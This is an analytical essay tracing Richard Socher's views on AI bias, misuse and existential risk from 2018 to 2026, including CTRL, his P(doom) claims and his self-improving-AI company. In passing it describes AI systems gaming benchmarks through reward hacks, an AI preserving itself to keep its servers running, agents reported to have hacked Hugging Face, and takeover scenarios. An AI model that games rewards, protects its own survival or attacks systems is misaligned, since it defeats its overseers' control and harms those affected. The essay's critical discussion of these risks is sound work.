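"Unlike a robot uprising, biased AI is not a hypothetical risk," Socher wrote in 2018, citing several examples. An AI that judged a beauty contest preferred light-skinned contestants. A Google algorithm labelled black people's faces as gorillas. In one study, an AI that reviewed CVs favoured European-American names over African-American ones, and in another an AI linked men's names with careers and mathematics and women's names with the arts. At Dreamforce he added that speech recognition works less well for women because it learns from more male voices.

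The examples show that bias is a real problem, but not that it is more serious than every other problem. Showing that would require comparing how likely and how bad the alternatives are, and Socher had already dismissed the main alternative, an AI takeover, as fiction.

Socher's favourite example was an imaginary bank. In 2019, he described one that had made fewer loans to women and to some minorities, so an algorithm trained on its records might rate them as bad risks. In the version he gave at an earlier Dreamforce panel, which CIO reported, only 5% of approved business loans had gone to female founders, so the algorithm would learn to count being a female founder against an applicant.

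Women's 5% share of approvals isn't quite enough to produce that result, which also depends on their share of applications. Suppose the bank approved 40% of all applications. If women made 5% of the applications, they were approved at the same rate as men, and the algorithm has no difference to learn. If women made 30% of them, about 7% of their applications were approved (0.05 × 0.40 / 0.30), compared with 54% of men's, and an algorithm that imitates past decisions will reproduce the gap.

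Socher's example also depends on what the algorithm predicts. It holds if the algorithm predicts the loan officer's decision. If it predicts repayment, a shortage of past loans to women makes its predictions about them less reliable, but not necessarily too pessimistic. A bank that held women to a higher standard may even find that the few who got loans repaid unusually well.

The obvious repair is to delete race and gender from the data. Socher suggested this himself, then pointed out why it can fail: American zip codes, or postcodes, often reveal race. Some invented numbers show how. Two districts each have 1,000 applicants. District A has 800 from a minority and 200 from the majority, and district B has the reverse. Everyone is equally creditworthy, but loan officers have approved 30% of minority applicants and 60% of majority applicants. The past approval rates are then:

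- district A: (800 × 0.3 + 200 × 0.6) / 1,000 = 36%
- district B: (200 × 0.3 + 800 × 0.6) / 1,000 = 54%

A model that is given postcodes but not race will wrongly learn that people in district A are worse applicants. If the bank then approves everyone whose score is above 50%, it accepts all applicants from district B and none from district A. As a result, 20% of minority applicants get a loan, compared with 80% of majority applicants. This 60-point gap is twice as large as when people discriminated openly, even though the bank has removed race from the data.

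This supports Socher's warning, reported in ITPro's *AI bias must be tackled to avoid it 'unknowingly' harming people*, that AI will "either amplify" bias "or keep it going". It fits less well with his statement in the 2019 article that algorithms "don't become biased on their own" and learn bias from us. Half of the final gap came from the loan officers and half from the 50% cut-off, an ordinary design choice that nobody made out of prejudice.

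### His remedies

The first remedy in the 2018 article is openness about data. Socher wanted to know where a dataset came from, who collected it and how, and he wanted models whose inner workings people could examine. In the bank example, asking these questions about the data would at least reveal that the records contain the loan officers' decisions.

Next he asked for more diverse teams, arguing that people who all think alike are less likely to notice bias. He cited a figure from Code.org, an education charity, that black, Latin American, American Indian and Native Pacific Islander students made up 17% of computer science majors. His reasoning is plausible, but neither article offers evidence that diverse teams build fairer systems. In the loan example, someone who has lived in district A might well think of postcodes sooner, though someone would still have to do the arithmetic.

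He also imagined a new job, the "AI Monitor", a person who checks what goes into an AI system and what comes out. The monitor would need to look at the totals, because someone who reviews applications one at a time could approve of each refusal in district A and miss the pattern. The monitor would also need to know the applicants' race, which the bank has deleted. Socher seems to have understood this in practice. When his team wanted to build its emotion classifier, he told them they could not release it until they had looked at "all protected classes", the groups that discrimination law covers.

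He was hopeful about reducing bias. He thought it infeasible to remove it from billions of people but "entirely possible" to build AI with less bias than its creators. He did not expect companies to manage alone. In the undated Salesforce interview, he suggested that regulation would be needed.

### Elections, misinformation and CTRL

Socher wrote little about misuse in his signed articles. In 2018 he compared AI to a hammer, which people can use for good or ill, and in 2019 he noted that a bigot could deliberately pick training data that shut women of colour out of loans. He was blunter on the earlier Dreamforce panel, where he said, according to CIO, "These algorithms can change elections for the worse, or spread misinformation."

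In the example he gave there, a publisher sets a harmless algorithm to maximise clicks. The algorithm finds that articles with a Terminator picture get more clicks, so more articles get one. Nobody misused the system or intended to frighten readers. It did what its owners had asked, but they had chosen the wrong goal. This is a mild case of the problem that Dafoe and Russell described, and Socher presented it as an ordinary fact about AI in use.

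Two years later his own group released a tool that could write misinformation. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), with Socher as last author, presented a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, the largest that anyone had made public. Users steer it by starting the text with a "control code", such as "Horror" or "Reviews", or with a web address, even an invented one. Given a made-up CNN address with a 2007 date and the words "us president meets british pm", the model wrote a CNN-style report of George W. Bush meeting Tony Blair that September, although Blair had left office in June.

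OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2 earlier that year because it feared misuse. Keskar and colleagues released everything. They argued that openness is central to science and that voluntary moratoriums have a poor record with technologies that have many uses. They took other precautions instead:

- Experts from the Partnership on AI, a consortium that included Salesforce, reviewed the model before its release.
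- The team held an exercise to imagine malicious uses.
- A code of conduct came with the model, though the paper admits it had no legal force.
- Users were asked to email the team about what they were doing with it, so that the team could watch for trouble afterwards.

Someone who wants to fake news reports will ignore the code of conduct and send no email, and nobody can recall a model once strangers have copied it. Of these steps, only the outside review could have stopped the release.

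CTRL also gave Socher's group a way to pursue the openness about data he had called for. Because each control code stands for a source of training text, the model can run in reverse and estimate which source a sentence most resembles. For a text x and a source c,

p(c|x) ∝ p(x|c) · p(c)

where p(x|c) is the probability that the model would write x under that code, and p(c) is the weight given to the source beforehand, which the team made equal for all. The method is fragile. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three sources include a conspiracy forum on the website Reddit, and without the full stop that forum drops out. The paper warns that the ranking is no guide to truth, and that the model has no notion of whether an association it has learned is good or bad.

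The paper's reasoning about misuse is hard to reconcile with Socher's reasoning about takeover. Keskar and colleagues say they considered "possibilities rather than probabilities" because formal risk assessment has done badly at foreseeing the most profound effects of new technology. By that standard, the lack of a current research path would be no reason to leave out a scenario. The discussion of misuse may not reflect Socher's own thinking, since he was one of five authors and Kathy Baxter, who worked on AI ethics at Salesforce, helped with the ethical questions. But he put his name to it eight months after calling rogue superintelligence science fiction.

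## How his views from 2023 to 2026 compare

In *Why AI is humanity's mirror*, a talk at the TEDAI conference in October 2023, Socher (2023) argued that AI mirrors both people's ingenuity and their flaws. He had already used the mirror image, and made the point about bias behind it, during his Salesforce years.

Socher said much more about risk in The Cognitive Revolution's *Amazing Answers*, a podcast interview with Nathan Labenz. He put his P(doom) at zero. The term is informal shorthand for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The transcript also has an estimate of "5 to 95 percent" under Socher's name, but it comes from a long question that Labenz asked. The podcast's website dates the episode to 1970. The conversation must have taken place in early 2024, because Socher mentions that his TED talk came out the week before and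 is still looking forward to the television series of *The Three-Body Problem*, which began that March.

### "P(doom) is still 0"

Socher argued that P(doom) should be a posterior probability, an estimate updated with data, and that no data so far suggested doom. But data change an estimate only if they are more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Weak AI systems would probably have done no catastrophic harm by 2024 whether or not stronger ones are dangerous, so their record can't bring the estimate down to zero.

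His other argument was about how language models learn. Training lowers a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. For a text of N words,

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N))^(1/N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A perfect predictor scores 1. Socher imagined a model working out that a text made only of the letter A would be perfectly predictable, and then killing everyone who might write anything else. He called this absurd, and for a model that only predicts words he was on firm ground. Training adjusts the model to fit texts that already exist, and nothing in the process rewards it for changing what people will write later.

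The argument doesn't cover systems that act. Labenz pointed out that an AI could get its agency from a prompt, and that models might soon prompt other models. In his experience, agents at the time rarely lost track of a goal but failed because they weren't competent enough, which he expected to improve. Socher agreed that actions were "clearly in the future", but spent most of his answer on how hard it is for an AI to book a flight well. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 are closer to what Labenz was worried about.

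Labenz also objected to the zero, saying that each disaster scenario might be extremely unlikely, but there are very many of them, so the total probability need not be small. With invented numbers of 1,000 independent scenarios and a probability of 1 in 10,000 for each, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. The risk may not be large, since nobody knows the real numbers, but dismissing scenarios one at a time can't show that it is small. Socher then changed his figure to "a tiny, tiny number". But his example was an alien species arriving with its own AI at some point in the next five billion years, and Labenz had asked about the next hundred years.

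Socher was happy for "a couple of researchers" to think about extinction, but he did not want it to take up billions of dollars or much of the public's attention. This is a more defensible form of his 2018 claim about distraction, since it is partly about money. He also repeated his remark about having enjoyed *The Terminator* as a boy, now complaining that the film's influence on the debate was "actively hurting" the European Union.

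He used two historical comparisons to argue for waiting. He said that planning countermeasures now was like planning to stop a rogue computer in the days of vacuum tubes, when any plan would have relied on parts that later machines don't have. He also said that none of the engineers who built the early internet foresaw that a foreign power might use it to interfere in elections. The second example counts against his argument at least as much as it supports it, because if leading experts failed to see a serious harm coming from their own invention, AI researchers' failure to see one coming is not very reassuring.

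Socher also had a new explanation for the missing research path. "No one works on AI that sets its own goals," he said, because nobody would pay for it. A company might spend billions on such a system, ask it to make money and find that it preferred to watch the sunset. That is a good reason to think firms won't build a disobedient machine on purpose, but it has little bearing on goals that a system picks up by accident in training, or on badly chosen goals that its owners give it. His explanation also seems at odds with his 2020 remark that the next level of AI research would be to let AI come up with its own objective function.

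### Regulating what people do with AI

The European Union was Socher's main example of bad regulation. He said Americans tend to wait until something goes wrong and someone sues, while Europeans legislate to prevent the harm. He thought both approaches were reasonable and noted that the United States also regulates medicines in advance. But he opposed a law that restricts models above a certain size for what they might do.

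His evidence was GPT-2, which OpenAI had at first withheld as too dangerous. He said that much more powerful models had since come out, and that he had seen neither an apocalypse nor a big change in misinformation. He had a stake in this because his own group had released CTRL in full in 2019. GPT-2 does look like a false alarm in hindsight, but a single case involving a weak model is limited evidence about models many times stronger.

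He did want the law to forbid some uses of AI. When Labenz brought up AI systems that design proteins, Socher called them "a great example for where regulation makes sense", because someone could use proteins to build a very bad virus, and governments can outlaw that. He compared it with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and which he said the United States had just banned. So his position was roughly to regulate dangerous uses and leave models alone, but that would mean restricting some research as well as applications, because gain-of-function work is research.

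Socher would not have restricted open protein models. Anyone who wants to make a virus needs a working laboratory, he argued, and anyone who has one can already make random changes to a protein, keep the versions that work best and repeat. Frances Arnold won a Nobel Prize for this method, called directed evolution. On this view the laboratory is the main obstacle, so controls belong there. But a few minutes earlier he had said that AI would transform medicine through its ability to model proteins. If AI finds useful proteins much faster than random changes do, it would presumably speed up the search for harmful ones too.

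### A company to build superintelligence

Socher founded Recursive Superintelligence early in 2026 and launched it on 13 May with $650 million in funding, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. SiliconANGLE reported in *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) that Alphabet's GV fund and venture capital firm Greycroft led the investment, and that chipmakers Nvidia and AMD joined. The company had fewer than 30 employees and had not released a product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026).

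The company called AI that recursively improves itself the "fastest path to superintelligence" in its launch statement, quoted in Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). It said it would start with AI that improves AI, then apply the method to every other science. For Socher, this continues an old project. Neural networks had replaced hand-made language features, but people still designed the networks, and later the prompts, by hand. He told Thought Economics in a 2026 interview that handing the research itself to AI was the next "and maybe last" level before superintelligence.

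The first results are modest. At a conference on 1 July, Socher (2026), in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, described a system that proposes an idea, implements it, tests it and uses the result to choose the next experiment. It had beaten the best earlier results on three tests:

| Test | Earlier best | Recursive's system |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of a small chat model after five minutes of training (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
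| Time to train a small language model to a set standard | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Efficiency of low-level programs for Nvidia chips (1 is the estimated optimum) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The gains on the first two tests are just under 3%. People had worked on the training-time record for over a year, often with AI, so even a small gain there is hard to get.

Socher told the audience that none of this is recursive self-improvement yet, because the system improved other programs and not itself. By his definition, recursive self-improvement needs an AI that has "a sense of self awareness of its own shortcomings" and full access to its own training and tools, and that then rebuilds all of it in the next version. By "self awareness" he seems to mean finding one's own faults, which doesn't require consciousness. Later that month the company signed a $410 million cloud computing deal, which Amazon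 announced in *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026). In the announcement, Socher said that the advantage would compound "as our research loops run autonomously". Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) quoted a physics professor who called full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

Recursive's official texts mention safety briefly. The launch statement refers to "safely creating such an advance", and the Amazon announcement refers to AI that experiments on "how to safely improve itself". The World Economic Forum's company profile, *Recursive Superintelligence*, mentions "safe, recursive self-improvement". None of the three explains what would make this safe.

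Socher's co-founder Jeff Clune has written the fullest statement, *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. In it, he says that he takes the risks "extremely seriously" and has lost sleep over them, and he tells worried readers that he shares their worry. He also co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science*, led by Yoshua Bengio, on managing extreme AI risks. He has warned that open-ended algorithms, the kind Recursive uses, pose a distinct risk because they are creative and can surprise their makers.

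Clune gives three reasons for going ahead anyway. He expects the benefits, such as cures for all diseases, to outweigh the risks. He thinks somebody will build self-improving AI in any case, so careful people should be among those who do. He and his colleagues have also developed methods that automatically search AI models for failures, which can help developers fix them. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because another well-funded competitor may bring the technology sooner and leave less time to make it safe. Clune promises that the company will "prioritize safety and alignment", but he names no test that a system must pass and no result that would make the company stop.

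### No motive, and paperclips nobody wants

Socher's case for safety in the Thought Economics interview is quite different from Clune's. He first said it was "totally unclear" why more intelligence should lead to a greater desire to kill everyone. He also argued that an AI that clever would know it needed people to maintain its servers.

He then discussed the field's best-known thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Socher found it silly and called it a mixture of "superintelligence and super stupidity", because the AI is clever enough to wipe out humanity but doesn't grasp that making paperclips nobody will buy is pointless.

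Bostrom's thesis that intelligence and goals can vary independently is a direct reply. The machine in the story may understand that nobody wants the paperclips, but it carries on because its goal is to make them, not to sell them. Socher implicitly gives it a more sensible goal, supplying customers, and judges its behaviour stupid by that standard. Bostrom claims that almost any goal gives an agent reason to protect itself and gather resources, not that intelligence produces a wish to kill. Socher's point about the servers grants part of this, since it assumes the AI plans for its own survival. The AI would protect people only for as long as it had no other way to keep the servers running.

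He could have made the stronger objection that today's AI doesn't look much like the machine in the story. Language models learn from human writing and pick up much of what people mean by a request. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) accepts that language models don't pursue arbitrary, incomprehensible goals, but adds that they "pose risks of their own".

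Recursive's own system checks each result for "reward hacks", tricks that raise the score without doing the job, before it counts the result as progress. Socher said his team had worked with Nvidia to rule them out in the chip programs. These checks are necessary because a capable optimiser may pursue the measure and ignore its purpose, as the paperclip machine does. A faked benchmark score is a long way from human extinction, but Socher can hardly think it impossible for a machine to be both clever and apparently stupid when his company tests for it.

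### Can defenders close every route?

Socher thought the doom argument was strongest when it involved a biological weapon. In the scenario he examined, people use a superintelligent AI to design a virus that spreads everywhere unnoticed and then kills everyone at once. He doubted that such a virus was possible. But if AI could design one that easily, he said, "I would just build a super vaccine". He also argued that the people who want to prevent such an attack have far more resources than the few who would want to carry it out.

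Behind this is a general argument about attack and defence. The interviewer mentions an essay without naming it, almost certainly the undated post in which superintelligence, according to Socher, in *AI Safety Paradox*, will end the attacker's usual advantage. An attacker needs to find only one way in, while a defender has to block them all. Socher assumes that a system has a large but finite number of attack routes, N_d, that the defender has a budget B_d, and that finding and closing one route costs c. The defender can then close

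N = B_d / c

routes. As AI makes intelligence cheaper, c falls and N rises until it reaches N_d, at which point no route is left open.

Socher puts the number of viable viruses at 40,000. If each is a route to close, a defender with $1 billion can close only 1,000 of them at $1 million per route, but all 40,000 at $25,000 per route. The arithmetic is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions.

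Cheap intelligence may lower the cost of finding a weakness much more than the cost of repairing it. If finding a route becomes free but closing it still costs $500,000, the same billion dollars will close 2,000 routes, or 5%, however clever the AI becomes. This gap is likely in biology because a virus copies itself, while a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it.

Closing nearly every route isn't enough either. If a defender has closed 99% of them and an attacker tries 500 at random, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The formula also doesn't account for time, and the defender has to finish before the attacker starts.

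The number of routes is also not fixed, because new software brings new flaws, sometimes in an update that repairs an old one. Socher's figure of 40,000 comes from an analysis by an AI agent of his company, You.com. It leaves out viruses that evolution would not keep stable, but someone designing a weapon may not care whether the virus lasts.

Socher states most of his assumptions openly and asks readers where his reasoning might fail. He concedes that his argument "breaks down" if attackers can cut their costs massively and defenders can't. He also thinks open-source AI makes a good outcome more likely because it gives attackers and defenders similar tools. This view fits his group's decision to release CTRL.

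Socher's argument is about misuse, a worry that his earlier texts hardly touched. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen argues that many people mistakenly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. He sees the basic danger as the power that superintelligence would give and the ease with which people could then make dangerous technologies. Socher at least offers an answer to that, but he has much less of an answer to loss of control, because his defence relies on a superintelligence that reliably does what the defenders ask. The interviewer took having several superintelligences to push P(doom) towards zero, but this helps only if enough of them are reliable in that way.

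### Old and new claims

| Subject | Salesforce years | Early 2024 | 2026 interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that sets its own goals | No research path leads to it | Nobody works on it, because nobody would pay | Not part of his definition of superintelligence |
| AI takeover | "Science fiction" | Zero, then "a tiny, tiny number" | No motive for it |
| Talk of extinction | Distracts from present harms | Wastes money and attention, and leads to bad laws | Relies on near-magical scenarios |
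| Misuse | A side issue in his articles | A real threat | The main scenario, which cheap defence defeats |
| Bias | The danger that matters now | One real problem among several | Not mentioned |
| Regulation | Needed | For dangerous uses, not for large models | Not mentioned |
| Jobs | AI will rarely remove whole occupations | AI will largely automate repetitive computer work within a few years | A painful transition, but people end up better off |

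Socher's reason for calm has changed the most. Before 2020 he said that there was no research path to dangerous superintelligence. In 2026 he says that there is a path to superintelligence, that his company is on it and that the result will favour defenders. These positions don't flatly contradict each other, because he limited the old statements to the research of the day and was mostly denying that AI would choose its own goals. But he can no longer use the old reason, so his calm now depends entirely on the claim that superintelligence will favour defenders.

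His definition of superintelligence also changed. In early 2024 he told The Cognitive Revolution that he might never call a system fully superintelligent unless it set its own goals. By that standard, either Recursive is not building superintelligence or it is building the kind of machine he had said nobody was working on. In 2026 he described intelligence to Thought Economics as a volume with many dimensions, such as language, vision and movement, none of them strictly necessary. This removes the conflict because the new definition doesn't require a system to set its own goals. A slide from his July talk lists "Survival & Replication" among ten spaces of intelligence, but he presented the list as a description of intelligence in general, not as a plan for his product.

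The vacuum-tube comparison is now an argument for planning countermeasures. Even if it was too early to plan them in 2024 because nobody knew what the dangerous machine would look like, that excuse is weaker for a company that is designing one. Socher also has more reason than before to reassure people. At Salesforce he sold software that sorted emails and answered customers, which had little to do with an AI takeover. Now the publisher of his book *The Eureka Machine* (Socher, 2026) promises in its description a superintelligence that improves itself until it reaches theoretical limits.

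Bias was once central to Socher's case, but he now discusses it less. In early 2024 he still named racism and sexism among the things AI picks up from the web, but only after a long argument against P(doom), and he quickly moved on to misuse. Bias doesn't come up in the 2026 interview or the essay on defence. The interviewer never asked about it, so he may well still care about it.
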